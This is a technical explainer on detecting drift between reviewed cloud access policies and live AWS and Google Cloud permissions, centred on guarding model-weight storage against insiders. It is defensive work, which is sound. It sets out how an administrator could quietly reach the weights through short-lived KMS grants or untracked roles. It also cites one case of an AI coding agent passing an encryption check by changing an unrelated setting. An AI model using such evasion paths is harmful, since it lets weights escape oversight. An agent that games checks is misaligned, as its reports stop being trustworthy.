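# Detecting drift between declared access policy and live cloud permissions

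## Declared policy, live permissions and how they come apart

Cloud access policies specify what each person or program may do with the files, machines and encryption keys that an organisation keeps with a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Many organisations write these policies as text, store the text under version control, and have a colleague review each change before it takes effect. The reviewed text is the declared policy. A tool then reads the text and sets up the cloud to match, a practice known as infrastructure as code. The leading tool is Terraform, which has 62% of the market according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

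When a request arrives, however, the provider checks it against the live permissions, not the reviewed text. Live permissions are the grants configured in the cloud at that moment, and anyone with enough rights can change them directly in a web console or with a single command. A permission that someone adds this way, without going through the reviewed policy, is an out-of-band grant. Drift is any difference between the declared policy and the live permissions.

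Drift is especially serious for model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who has copied them can keep running the model after their permission is revoked. Insiders who can already change permissions are best placed to grant access without review. Several companies sell software that looks for drift, but how well it works against these insiders depends on how soon it reports a new grant, who receives the alert, and whether the insiders can turn the alert off.

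### How the cloud decides a request

Suppose a company stores its model weights as encrypted files in an AWS storage bucket, a named container for files. The reviewed policy admits only one training service and two named engineers. On AWS, people and programs usually get access through a role, an identity that has permissions but no lasting password. A person or program "assumes" the role and receives credentials that expire. The training service's role is called `trainer`, and the two engineers assume a role called `weights-reader`.

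AWS (2025) describes the checks that follow when one of the engineers asks for a file. AWS refuses requests by default, so a request that no policy allows will fail. It first searches every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request, and a single such statement blocks it whatever the other policies allow. If there is none, AWS checks any limits the organisation has placed on whole accounts. Resource control policies limit what anyone can do to an account's resources, and service control policies limit what an account's own identities can do. AWS then checks the bucket's own policy, the policies on the engineer's role, any permissions boundary (a maximum for that one role), and any further limit on the temporary session.

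According to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*, an ordinary request inside one account needs an allow from either the bucket's policy or the role's policy, and an explicit deny in any policy overrides it. The company can therefore have a bucket policy that allows only the intended users and still give access to someone else whose role's policy allows it.

To download a file encrypted with a key from AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), the caller also needs permission to decrypt with that key, as AWS explains. The storage service keeps an encrypted data key beside each file. On a download, it sends the data key to KMS to be decrypted, then uses the result to decrypt the file. KMS has stricter permission rules than the bucket. AWS notes that a role's policy allowing use of the key has no effect unless the key's own policy permits such policies to work. Even the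 account's root user, which has full access by default elsewhere, has no access to a key without an explicit allow.

### Where an extra grant can sit

The most obvious place for drift is a policy attached to an identity. Someone might give a dashboard's role a policy that allows it to read the bucket and decrypt with the key. If the key's policy lets identity policies grant access to the key, the dashboard can then read the weights. The bucket's and key's own policies have not changed, so a reviewer who reads only those two will not see the new access.

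The next place to look is the bucket's own policy, where an added line can grant access that a role's permissions boundary doesn't limit. If the line names the role, the boundary still applies. But if it names one particular session of the role, within the same account, the grant holds even if the boundary never mentions the bucket, and only an explicit deny or one of the account-wide ceilings can stop it. A company that relies on boundaries as its safety net therefore has to read its bucket policies as well.

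The key's policy is harder to read because its most common form names no individual users or roles. When a company creates a key through the API without writing a policy, KMS supplies a default policy with one statement, described in AWS's *Default key policy*. The statement names the whole account and lets identity policies control access to every operation on the key, but it doesn't give any individual user or role access itself. AWS's *Examining the key policy* notes that users and roles might therefore have access to the key without appearing in its policy. Where policies refer to tags or aliases, a person who can edit those can also change who can use the key.

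KMS also has grants, which are not part of any of these files. A grant lets one identity perform listed operations on one key. AWS recommends caution about who may create grants, because the creator need not hold the permission being granted and the recipient can belong to a different account or organisation. One key can have up to 50,000 grants.

In IAM (identity and access management), AWS's permission system, a role's trust policy determines who may assume the role. Reviewers checking who can read the weights can easily skip this policy because it doesn't mention buckets or keys. But a trust policy can name an entire account instead of a single person, and then any identity in that account with permission to assume the role can do so. AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* warns that this may admit more callers than the writer intended and recommends naming specific identities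 instead.

Finally, the grant may be made outside the cloud, in the company's identity provider. This is the staff directory, such as Okta or Microsoft's Active Directory, through which employees usually sign in. When the directory authenticates users through SAML, a common sign-in standard, it also maps people to AWS roles. AWS advises companies to assign access to groups rather than individuals, so that an employee who moves to another group automatically receives that group's permissions. This is good advice for most purposes, but it also means that a routine staffing change can grant access to the weights, even if the person making the change has never heard of the weights bucket.

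### Why the files have to be read together

Here is a configuration in which every piece would pass an ordinary review. `on-call` is a role for staff who respond to outages.

| Where | What it contains | Why a reviewer would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policy | `trainer` and `weights-reader` may read files | It matches the declared policy |
| Key policy | The default statement, naming the account | It names no person or role |
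| Policy on `weights-reader` | Read the bucket; decrypt with the key | The two engineers need both |
| Trust policy of `weights-reader` | Identities in this account may assume the role | Only the two engineers had permission to assume it when the company wrote it |
| Policy on `on-call` | May assume any role whose name ends in `-reader` | It gives read-only access during outages and never mentions the weights |
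| Company directory | Members of the on-call group sign in as `on-call` | It is a staff rota |

A contractor joins the rota, and a manager adds the contractor to the group. The contractor signs in and receives the `on-call` role. That role's policy permits assuming `weights-reader` because of how the name ends, and the trust policy of `weights-reader` accepts any identity in the account with that permission. As `weights-reader`, the contractor requests a file, and the bucket's policy allows the request. The key's default statement lets the policy on `weights-reader` grant access to the key, and that policy allows decryption. The storage service returns the decrypted weights.

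The declared policy lets two engineers read the bucket, but everyone on the rota can read it. No file mentions both the contractor and the weights. If all five cloud policies are in the repository, the live copies can match them word for word, in which case a line-by-line comparison will find no differences. Replacing the account in the trust policy with the two engineers' identities would close the path, but a reviewer has to trace the whole path to know which line to change.

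The contractor's effective permissions are what the contractor can do once AWS has combined every layer of grants and denials. No single document shows them all. AWS sells an analysis that works them out for people and programs inside an organisation. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* lists finding "complex access paths" that arise from identity and resource policies in combination as one of its uses. According to AWS, before this analysis existed, security teams either reviewed policies by hand or relied on tools that match patterns in the text. A tool searching for the bucket's name would have missed the `on-call` policy.

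Even the computed answer is partial for this bucket. Going by the list of supported types in AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria*, the analysis covers storage buckets but not KMS keys, so a company has to determine separately who can decrypt with the key. The findings list AWS users and roles, so the company also has to match each role to the directory's membership list to find out which people it covers.

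### Kinds of drift

Yang and colleagues define infrastructure drift as divergence between the live state of the cloud and the code meant to describe it. In their account, Terraform works with the configuration files that engineers write and a state file, which records the resources it manages and their attributes. The cloud has no central list to check these against. A program has to query each resource for its state, and it can only do so if it already knows the resource exists. This makes some divergences much easier to find than others.

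Suppose an engineer uses the web console to add a third role to the weights bucket's policy, changing a setting on a managed resource. Terraform already has the bucket's policy in its state file, so the next plan (a preview of the changes Terraform would make) will show the extra role and list it for removal.

Now suppose the engineer leaves the bucket's policy alone and creates a new role with a policy that allows it to read the bucket and use the key. Terraform has no record of that role and does not search for it, so the plan can show that nothing needs changing. That is correct for every resource Terraform manages, but the plan does not cover the new role. Yang and colleagues write that engineers have to search through code changes, tickets and audit logs (the provider's records of administrative calls, with caller and time) across several services and regions to find it.

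Comparing declared and live permissions at intervals can miss a grant that exists only briefly. KMS grants are the clearest case, because an administrator can create one, use it and delete it without changing any key policy or identity policy. AWS states that a new grant usually takes effect within a few seconds, and a token that comes with it makes it usable immediately. Comparisons made an hour before and an hour after would find the same permissions. The audit log records the grant, but software that reads the log may discard the record. NSync, the system that Yang and colleagues built to update code from audit logs, discards resources that someone created and then deleted, and cancels out pairs of attachments and detachments. This is the right choice for keeping code current, because there is nothing left to write down, but it would remove the evidence needed to catch a theft.

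### Why engineers go around the code

Most out-of-band changes are made for mundane reasons. Yang and colleagues identify three from interviews with a major cloud provider. The first is incident response. When production breaks, engineers need an immediate fix, so they use quick scripts or automated runbooks and plan to update the code later, which leads to drift if they never do. The second is performance tuning, where an engineer can test a series of settings from a dashboard instead of writing and deploying code for every trial. The third is debugging, where engineers turn on extra logging, tracing or temporary dashboards that infrastructure code does little to support.

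The weights bucket could easily drift in this way. Suppose a training run fails at night because it cannot load a saved model. The engineer on call gives their own role permission to read the bucket, finds the corrupted file, and leaves the permission in place. Or a debugging tool gets read access for an afternoon and keeps it for a year. Tuning seems less likely to affect permissions. The interviews give reasons for drift but not their frequencies, so the belief that most drift is innocent rests on how ordinary the reasons are. It would still be surprising if that belief were wrong. All of these engineers are doing their jobs, and Yang and colleagues call such changes valid. They also point out the harm in treating them as invalid, since Terraform's next update will overwrite a manual change to a managed resource, which can bring back the outage that the change fixed.

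Some drift occurs without anyone bypassing the declared policy. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns et al., 2026) describes faults during cloud setup, where a bug in a module, a plugin or the provider's own interface leaves resources half configured, for example with permissions that reach only some of the services they should. Automated software updates can alter settings later. Permissions can also widen without a change to any file. The standard policy for AWS KMS key administrators uses wildcards to allow all operations whose names begin with certain verbs, so administrators automatically gain access to any matching operation that AWS adds.

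The team that maintains the code often cannot see when or why a live permission changed. When a drift alert flags an unexpected permission on the weights bucket, the most likely explanation is that a colleague granted the permission in a hurry.

### The administrator who makes the grant on purpose

Someone who means harm can exploit that presumption of innocence. A privileged administrator (a person or program that can change permissions and perhaps the monitoring too) can reach the weights by granting themselves permission, without breaking into anything.

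An administrator of an AWS KMS key can gain access to the weights it protects in a few steps. When a company creates a key in the web console, it can name key administrators, who may manage the key but may not encrypt or decrypt with it. Nominally, this separates the people who manage the key from the people who can read the weights. But administrators can change the key's policy and create grants, so AWS warns that they "can give themselves and others AWS KMS permissions not specified in this policy". An administrator can create a grant that lets a role they control decrypt with the key. The role also needs permission to read the bucket, which the administrator can add with one more API call if they can edit identity policies. They can then download the files, remove the extra policy and delete the grant.

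Each of these calls also has legitimate uses. AWS services create grants on behalf of users and retire them as soon as a task is done, so short-lived grants are normal on a busy key. If an on-call engineer adds a read permission to a role and removes it an hour later, the audit log looks the same as if a malicious insider had done it. A hurried engineer adds the permission wherever is quickest, often on a resource that Terraform manages, where the next plan will show it. A careful malicious insider can use a new role that Terraform does not track, or a grant that is gone before the next comparison, and can act on a night when a real outage would explain the change.

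AI companies have reason to take insider threats seriously, though there is little public evidence of this particular method. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, reported on an alleged attempt to make a recording at OpenAI. Researchers said the case showed why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. It did not depend on cloud permissions, but it also concerned an insider.

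Tools that detect accidental drift don't need to be fast, because a forgotten permission will still be there next week. When an administrator deliberately grants access that the policy forbids, detection may be useful only within minutes, unless a safeguard stops the grant from taking effect. One such safeguard is two-party control, which requires a second person to approve sensitive actions. The administrator may also have rights over the tools that would report the grant.

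## The case for comparing the cloud with the repository

Suppose an administrator lets an internal dashboard read the weights bucket. The grant breaks no general security rule, because the bucket is still private, the files are still encrypted, and the dashboard belongs to the company. The only problem is that nobody approved it. A tool can detect that only if it has a record of what people approved, and the repository that holds the declared policy is usually the only such record.

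If a company treats the repository as the truth and every difference from it as drift, it doesn't have to guess which kinds of grant an insider might try, because any extra grant counts. It also knows exactly which permissions to restore. And if engineers make their routine changes through the repository, few of them need rights to change the cloud directly, so a direct change is unusual enough to be worth asking about. But the comparison can only cover what the code describes, and the code often leaves out some of the permissions that matter.

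The idea predates the cloud. In 1993 Mark Burgess, then at the University of Oslo, released CFEngine, a program that took a description of how each computer should be set up and repeatedly corrected any computer that departed from it. In 2017 the software company Weaveworks coined the term GitOps for a similar practice that keeps the description in Git, a version-control system. OpenGitOps, a standards project founded by Amazon, Red Hat, Weaveworks and others, later set out four principles: teams should state the desired condition of a system declaratively, keep that statement in a store that preserves every version, have software agents pull it automatically, and have those agents continuously observe the real system and try to make it match. Red Hat says automated actions should reconcile the desired and actual states if they differ "for any reason", which would include a well-intentioned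 change by an engineer.

### How Terraform compares code with cloud

*terraform plan command*, a manual page from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, describes the comparison. Terraform first reads the current settings of every live object in its state file, to bring that record up to date. It then compares the code with the record and proposes changes that would make the live objects match the code.

Suppose the code allows two roles, `trainer` and `weights-reader`, to read the weights bucket, and someone adds `dashboard` to the bucket's policy in the web console.

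| Stage | Code | Terraform's record | Live bucket policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds `dashboard` | Two roles | Two roles | Three roles |
| Terraform reads the live policy | Two roles | Three roles | Three roles |
| Terraform proposes removing `dashboard` | Two roles | Three roles | Three roles |
| An engineer applies the proposal | Two roles | Two roles | Two roles |

A plan changes nothing in the cloud, so a company can run one on a schedule just to look for drift. HashiCorp provides an option that makes the command finish with code 0 if there are no changes to make, 2 if there are changes, and 1 if there was an error. The scheduled job should raise an alert on 2. It should also raise one on 1, because a plan that failed to read the bucket can't rule out drift. A 2 can also mean that a colleague has merged a change but not yet applied it, so the results are clearer when the job runs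 on the code that Terraform last applied.

Some of the other options weaken the check. Engineers can speed up a plan by telling Terraform not to read the live objects first, but HashiCorp warns that Terraform will then ignore external changes, which a drift check is meant to find. They can also restrict a plan to named resources and their dependencies, but HashiCorp advises against doing this routinely because drift elsewhere can go undetected.

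A third option, refresh-only mode, updates Terraform's record to match the cloud without changing the code. HashiCorp suggests it when someone changed a resource on purpose, for instance during an incident. The new access does not become part of the declared policy, because the code still lists only two roles. The next ordinary plan will therefore propose removing `dashboard` again.

### Argo CD and self-healing

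Terraform makes this comparison only when a person or a scheduled job runs it. A reconciliation controller keeps repeating the comparison and can correct the differences it finds. Argo CD, one of the best known, works with Kubernetes, a system for running applications across a group of machines called a cluster. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) describes Argo CD as a controller that monitors running applications and compares their live state with the target state in Git.

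With its default settings, Argo CD does not reverse every manual change to a cluster. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* explains that a company first has to turn on automated sync, which applies new commits from Git to the cluster. Even then, Argo CD normally makes one sync attempt for each combination of commit and parameters. If someone edits the cluster by hand after Argo CD has applied the latest commit, Argo CD marks the application as out of sync but leaves the edit in place. To have such edits reversed, the company must also turn on self-healing, which makes Argo CD apply the same commit again, by default after a few seconds.

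As a safety measure, Argo CD's automated sync does not delete a resource that has disappeared from Git unless the company enables pruning. Pruning is meant for resources that used to be in Git, so it does little about a permission that someone created by hand and never committed. A failed correction can also leave a manual change in place, because Argo CD does not repeat a failed sync of the same commit unless the company configures retries.

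A company could therefore install Argo CD, see it deploy every commit correctly for a year, and wrongly conclude that it would also undo a permission granted outside the repository. To be sure, the company would have to check the settings, or make a harmless manual change and see whether Argo CD reverts it.

A bigger problem for model weights is that Argo CD compares Git with the live state of the cluster. If the weights are in an AWS storage bucket, AWS's permission system controls who can read them, and changing the bucket's policy does not change the cluster. Flux, the other well-known GitOps tool, also reconciles Kubernetes resources.

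Companies can extend Kubernetes to manage the bucket. *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a team defines a new type of Kubernetes resource and adds a controller that makes the real system match it. Crossplane and AWS Controllers for Kubernetes do this for cloud services. A team can write the bucket's policy as a Kubernetes resource and store it in Git, and the controller then calls AWS to set the policy.

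This creates two comparisons instead of one. Argo CD compares Git with the Kubernetes resource, and the extra controller compares the Kubernetes resource with AWS. If an administrator adds a third role, `dashboard`, directly in AWS, the Kubernetes resource still lists two roles, as Git does, so Argo CD can report that everything is in sync. Only the extra controller can detect the third role. A team that relies on this arrangement needs to know how often that controller reads AWS and what it does when it finds a difference, which Argo CD's dashboard does not show.

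### Permissions outside the code

None of this helps if the grant is on a resource that the code doesn't describe, such as a new role that an administrator has allowed to read the bucket and use the key. Terraform's refresh covers, in HashiCorp's words, "the resources tracked by the state file", so the plan reports no changes.

Most companies already have live resources that Terraform doesn't track, so one more untracked role would not stand out. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Firefly in which only 6% of practitioners reported that code covered all their infrastructure. Firefly sells software for finding infrastructure that code doesn't cover, so it benefits from a low figure. But even if the true share were several times higher, most companies would still have untracked resources.

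Complete coverage would not fully solve the problem either, because large companies divide their code among teams. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, note that each infrastructure-as-code workflow tracks only its own state and misses changes made by other workflows. For example, the analytics team might create the `dashboard` role in its own repository, with permission to read every bucket in the account. Its reviewers might approve the role, and both its plan and the weights team's plan would match the cloud. The dashboard could then read the weights if the key's policy allowed it, but neither team would have any drift to investigate.

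Yang and colleagues name Firefly and Env0 as commercial tools that try to find unmanaged resources by scanning the whole cloud account. They point out that keeping the resulting inventory current requires constant calls to the provider across every region and resource type, which costs money, can exceed the provider's rate limits and delays detection. Another tool, Spacelift, handles drift only in resources that the code already manages. For the weights bucket, a company could reasonably limit the scan to roles, policies and key grants in the one account that holds the weights. That would cost much less than scanning everything, but someone would still have to decide which unmanaged roles are legitimate.

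### Declaring one grant or the whole list

Even when the bucket is in the code, a comparison may miss an extra grant on it. Whether it does depends on how the engineer wrote the declaration, which reviewers can easily overlook.

Google Cloud offers the clearest example. A role there is a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to members, whereas in AWS a role is an identity. Pulumi's *BucketIAMMember* (2026), documentation for a competitor to Terraform, lists three ways to declare who may use a Google storage bucket. `BucketIAMPolicy` sets the bucket's entire policy and replaces the existing one. `BucketIAMBinding` sets the full list of members for one role and leaves other roles unchanged. `BucketIAMMember` gives one role to one member and leaves the role's other members unchanged.

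Suppose the code lets two engineers view the files in the weights bucket, and an administrator then gives a contractor access in the console. What a comparison reveals depends on what each declaration controls.

| Declaration in the code | Contractor added to the same role | Contractor given a different role |
|---|---|---|
| `BucketIAMPolicy` | Appears as drift | Appears as drift |
| `BucketIAMBinding` | Appears as drift | Does not appear |
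| `BucketIAMMember` | Does not appear | Does not appear |

With `BucketIAMMember`, the tool checks that both engineers still have access, and they do, so it finds nothing wrong. `BucketIAMBinding` would detect a contractor added to the engineers' viewing role, but not one whom the administrator made a storage admin, a role that also allows reading the files. `BucketIAMPolicy` would detect either change. However, it covers only the bucket's own policy, so it would miss a role granted on the surrounding Google Cloud project, which also applies to the buckets inside it.

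Declarations that control a whole list are the safest for detecting drift, but Google Cloud's guidance for Terraform recommends declaring single members or using Google's own module. It warns that whole-list declarations will remove roles that Google Cloud manages automatically, which can disrupt some services. The recommendation seems sensible for most resources, since a broken service is more likely than an undeclared reader. But Google Cloud also accepts that whole-list declarations may make sense for resources that one Terraform configuration manages completely. A bucket of model weights with a handful of approved readers fits that description well. Pulumi also warns against declaring the whole policy alongside either of the narrower forms, because the declarations will "fight over what your policy should be".

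AWS users face the same choice with the policies attached to a role. In *Exclusive Relationship Management Resources*, a design proposal for the plug-in that connects Terraform to AWS, jar-b (2024) explains how the choice arose. Engineers used to list a role's inline policies (policies that exist only as part of that role) inside the role's declaration. Terraform then controlled the whole list and could remove any policy missing from the code. This made the plug-in complicated, and a failure partway through could leave a role half configured, so the maintainers moved towards declaring each policy separately. With separate declarations, Terraform no longer controlled the whole list, and jar-b writes that users often cited this as a reason not to switch.

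The proposal restores that control through an additional declaration whose name ends in `_exclusive`. The engineer names a role and lists every inline policy it should have. Terraform detects any others when it makes a plan and removes them when someone applies the plan. Pulumi now documents an equivalent for managed policies, which are standalone and can be attached to several roles. A team needs both kinds to control everything attached to `weights-reader`, since a declaration covering inline policies will not reveal an extra managed one. The proposal also lists users, groups and network rules as other candidates, but not grants on encryption keys.

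According to Pulumi's documentation, the tool currently detects this kind of drift reliably only if the engineer adds an option that refreshes its record of the cloud first. Also according to the documentation, deleting the exclusive declaration from the code stops Pulumi from checking for extra policies but does not detach any. A reviewer could easily mistake that deletion for tidying up, because nobody's access changes at the time.

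### When the reading itself is wrong

A comparison also fails if the tool misreads the cloud's permissions. A request for the grants on an encryption key might return an empty list because there are none, or because the request failed without an error. A tool that can't distinguish these cases will report the key as clean in both.

Abuzakuk and colleagues built RIVA to deal with this problem in language-model agents, programs in which a model chooses commands to run, reads the results and decides what to do next. RIVA divides the work between two agents. A verifier reads the infrastructure code and picks a property to check, such as whether a particular machine is reachable. A tool generation agent writes and runs a command to check it, then stores the command, the result and a short interpretation in a shared history. The verifier can't judge that property until the history contains results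 from K different commands, with K fixed beforehand. The idea is that two different commands are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

They tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research test environment that injects faults into cloud applications and asks agents to detect, locate or diagnose them. To simulate a faulty tool, they made the command for reading logs or the one for reading performance metrics return empty text. A standard single agent completed 27.3% of tasks when one of these tools was faulty, while RIVA with K set to 2 completed 50.0%. With every tool working, the single agent completed 28.0% and RIVA completed 43.8%.

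Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the improvement with working tools to splitting the job between two agents. Their results make this doubtful, because RIVA with K set to 1 still has two agents and completed only 27.7% of tasks, about the same as the single agent. The improvement seems to come from requiring a second command. With K set to 3, RIVA completed no tasks, because AIOpsLab did not offer three different ways to check the same thing and the agents searched for a third until they ran out of steps.

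RIVA did better with a broken metrics tool (53.3%) than with everything working (43.8%), which suggests that the exact percentages are very noisy. The tests used gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model from 2025 that is far weaker than the best current models, so today's agents would probably complete more of these tasks. The tasks also involved faults in running applications, not unauthorised permissions. Abuzakuk and colleagues call AIOpsLab too restrictive for a full assessment.

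An ordinary program can compare two lists of roles exactly, so a company does not need a language model for that. It can still check by a second route, for example by running a Terraform plan and separately searching the audit log for changes to the bucket's policy. If one route finds a new reader and the other doesn't, someone should find out why. Using two routes works well against accidental faults, which tend to be independent of each other, but an administrator who wants to hide a grant might be able to interfere with both.

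### Reverting or reporting the change

Once a tool has found `dashboard` in the bucket's policy, the company can remove it, alert someone, or change the code to include it. Strict GitOps calls for removing it. Removal cuts off the access without waiting for a person to respond, whether the grant was a mistake or an attack. But it can also undo an emergency fix and restart the outage.

Reapplying the code automatically can hide an attack from later comparisons. Suppose a scheduled job applies the Terraform code every hour without approval. At ten past nine, an administrator adds `dashboard` to the bucket's policy and uses it to copy the weights. At ten o'clock, Terraform removes `dashboard`. Anyone who runs a plan after that will find that the code and the cloud match.

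After the reversal, the audit log should still contain the administrator's call and Terraform's correction, and the scheduled job may have kept its output. But people need a reason to search those records, and a visible difference between the code and the cloud would have given them one. If the company treats each successful correction as a problem solved, nobody may ask who added the role or what it was used to read in the meantime. The correction also doesn't recover the copied weights or remove the administrator's rights to do the same thing again.

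Companies can avoid most of this by recording the difference and sending an alert before they correct it. By default, Terraform's apply command shows a plan and asks a person to approve it, so an unattended job removes a chance for someone to notice the difference. The job can save the plan to a file before applying it. HashiCorp notes that a saved plan contains the full configuration and all the values involved in the proposed changes, in readable text, so the file is useful evidence but needs careful storage. In Argo CD, turning off self-healing does not reliably preserve evidence because, according to its documentation, if an application draws on several sources, a change in one of them can still trigger a sync that overwrites manual changes.

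Reporting alone preserves the evidence and lets an engineer judge whether the change was legitimate, but the access remains in place while the engineer decides. The strict approach counts every difference, so the engineer may have many to review. In a test that Bhagvanthakur (2026) describes in *Demo*, Terraform's plan flagged, without ranking them, all 62 changes the test introduced. Only 8 concerned security, and more than half were routine adjustments to the number of running machines.

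The number of harmless differences may grow as companies let AI agents operate their clouds. Li and colleagues describe agents and human operators independently changing the same resources, each seeing only part of what the others are doing. A company could still apply the strict approach to its weights bucket, where legitimate changes should be few, and a looser one to everything else.

### Writing the change into the code

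The remaining option is to accept the live change and update the repository to match. This suits cases where an engineer made the change to fix an outage and never updated the code. Updating it by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built NSync to automate the work.

NSync starts from the audit log instead of Terraform's state file. Every console click, command and script ends up as a call to the provider, so the log can show a new role that a Terraform plan would miss. NSync first discards read-only calls, repeated attempts and fields such as timestamps. A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. Call names are not always a reliable guide, since `CreateTags`, for example, updates an existing resource. NSync groups the labelled calls by resource and keeps the changes still in effect at the end.

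A language-model agent then edits the Terraform code. It can't safely test its edits on the live cloud, so it relies on read-only tools. One lists the resources that still differ and where they belong in the code. Another prompts the agent to review its edits for mistakes and unnecessary changes. The agent also keeps notes from successful repairs to reuse on the same project.

To test NSync, Yang and colleagues created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most of the scenarios from AWS's published runbooks for common maintenance tasks. For each case, they altered a copy of the project's code and deployed it from a separate workspace, so the original workspace had no record of the change. They counted a repair as correct if Terraform compared the repaired code with the altered cloud and planned no changes except importing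 the new resources into its records.

NSync produced a correct repair within three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the first attempt, the success rates were 80% and 49%. The tool that lists remaining differences contributed most. Removing it on one project cut NSync's success rate within three attempts from 98% to 60%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

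These are good results for keeping code up to date, but the test treats every live change as correct. NSync would get full marks for copying an attacker's grant into the repository. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool assumes all detected changes belong in the code, and they leave deciding which ones to revert for future work. They also describe a case where the general-purpose agent concluded that applying the existing code would fix the drift. The test counted this as an error because it would undo the live change, but it would be the right answer if the change were an unapproved grant on the weights bucket.

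Their scenarios also include changes to access. One of the AWS runbooks on their list exempts a chosen identity from every deny statement in a bucket's policy. An engineer might have a good reason to run it, but a malicious administrator could use it to get past a rule that protects the weights. The resulting code change would look equally tidy in both cases.

Suppose NSync finds the call that added `dashboard` and writes a patch adding `dashboard` to the bucket's policy in the code. If the company merges such patches automatically, the unapproved grant becomes declared policy, and the next plan will show no changes. If a colleague later removes the grant in the console, Terraform will treat the removal as drift and propose restoring the dashboard's access.

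Human review prevents this only if the reviewer understands that the permission in an NSync patch is already live. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) notes that with an ordinary patch, a permission takes effect once someone applies the change. Rejecting that patch therefore keeps the permission out. If the reviewer rejects an NSync patch, however, the dashboard keeps its access until someone also removes the grant from the cloud. The reviewer will want to know who made the grant and when, but NSync strips timestamps early on, and its standard format for describing each call has no field for the caller. A company using such a system for permissions should attach the original log entries to the patch.

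The reviewer also has to check that the patch does what it should. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a Terraform file that failed a disk encryption check, but instead turned off the machine's public network address. The file was valid and the change looked like a security improvement, but it had nothing to do with encryption. NSync's comparison with the live cloud should catch many errors of this kind, though it can't establish whether anyone should have made the live change.

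Li and colleagues also object that systems like NSync act only after the code and the cloud have diverged. They propose CloudWeaver, which checks operations before they reach the provider and holds back those that conflict. They designed it to stop people and agents from disrupting each other's work. An administrator who could call the provider directly could bypass it.

For most cloud resources, writing live changes back to the repository with a human reviewer seems a reasonable default, because most drift is probably well meant and reverting it can cause outages. These reasons are much weaker for the weights bucket. There, the company should save the evidence, alert someone other than the person who made the grant, and remove the access straight away, because it may lose the weights if it leaves the access in place while it decides. If an engineer did need the access to fix a training run,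 a colleague can approve a patch and Terraform can restore the permission, though the company would lose some training time.

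## The case for judging live permissions by rules

A company that investigates every difference between its code and its cloud will spend much of its time on harmless changes. If the code itself grants too much access, the comparison will miss the problem because the cloud matches the code. Many security teams therefore judge each live setting by whether it is dangerous, whether or not it matches the code.

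To judge live permissions by rules, a team needs written rules, such as "no storage bucket may be open to the public", and software that checks live settings against them. The rules also apply to resources that no repository describes. This is an advantage over Terraform, since a public bucket is just as dangerous if someone made it by hand. The approach is weaker for permissions given to the company's own staff, because a rule general enough for every bucket can't specify who should read one particular bucket.

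### How AWS Config checks a rule

According to AWS, its rule checker, AWS Config, starts by discovering the supported resources in a company's account and recording each one's settings in a configuration item. Its configuration recorder then stores a new item whenever a resource changes. Config gets the details by making the same read-only calls an engineer would use to inspect the resource, and it does this for related resources too. If someone edits firewall rules that several machines share, Config writes new items for the rules and for each machine. It also re-examines resources periodically to pick up changes that did not come through the API.

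By default, Config records every resource type it supports in a region, but a company can choose a shorter list. If the list includes buckets but not roles, Config will write a new item when someone edits the weights bucket's policy, but not when someone attaches a policy to the `dashboard` role.

Each rule runs a small program on Lambda, AWS's service for running short pieces of code on demand. The program checks a resource's settings and marks the resource compliant or noncompliant. Some rules run when a resource changes and others run on a schedule.

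The ready-made rule closest to a declared policy for the weights is AWS's *s3-bucket-policy-grantee-check*. The company gives it a list of the identities that a bucket's policy may admit, in this case `trainer` and `weights-reader`. If an administrator then adds `dashboard` to the policy, the check proceeds as follows:

1. Config detects the change and records a new configuration item for the bucket.
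2. The change triggers the rule.
3. The rule's program compares every statement in the bucket's policy with the list and finds `dashboard`, which is not on it.
4. Config marks the bucket as noncompliant.
5. Config sends a notification to a message channel that people or programs can subscribe to.

How long this takes depends partly on how often the company has Config record changes. In the last step, Config sends a compliance notification only when a resource's compliance status changes. If the bucket was already noncompliant because of an old, unfixed exception, adding a second unapproved reader doesn't trigger one. Config can still send a separate message about the edit itself, but it sends one for every recorded change, including harmless ones. A team that relies on compliance alerts should therefore not leave an exception unfixed on the weights bucket.

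The rule also checks only the bucket's own policy. It can't detect a policy on the `dashboard` role that gives the same access, and it counts a bucket with no policy as compliant. If the company's bucket policy contains a deny statement that blocks everyone but the approved readers, an administrator could delete the whole policy and the bucket would still pass.

Two similar AWS rules check only what a bucket policy lets other AWS accounts do. One lets a company supply a model policy of up to 1,024 characters, which AWS calls an "upper bound". The other, *s3-bucket-blacklisted-actions-prohibited*, checks that the policy doesn't let another account perform certain actions, such as deleting files. A policy that gave a colleague in the same account too much access would pass both rules.

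### Scanning a whole estate

A posture scanner applies a library of such rules to everything a company runs in the cloud, often across several providers. According to Google Cloud, its long-standing scanner, Security Health Analytics, runs all its checks on every enrolled project at regular intervals and also runs some when a resource changes. It can also scan AWS and Azure, but only at intervals.

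For storage buckets, it checks settings such as public access, encryption with the customer's own key, file retention and whether old versions are kept. For encryption keys, it checks rotation, public access and separation of duties (the same person should not both manage a key and use it). It also flags members from outside the organisation and very broad roles. A bucket of model weights should pass all of these checks, but it could do so with two approved readers or with two hundred, as long as the readers were employees with suitably narrow roles.

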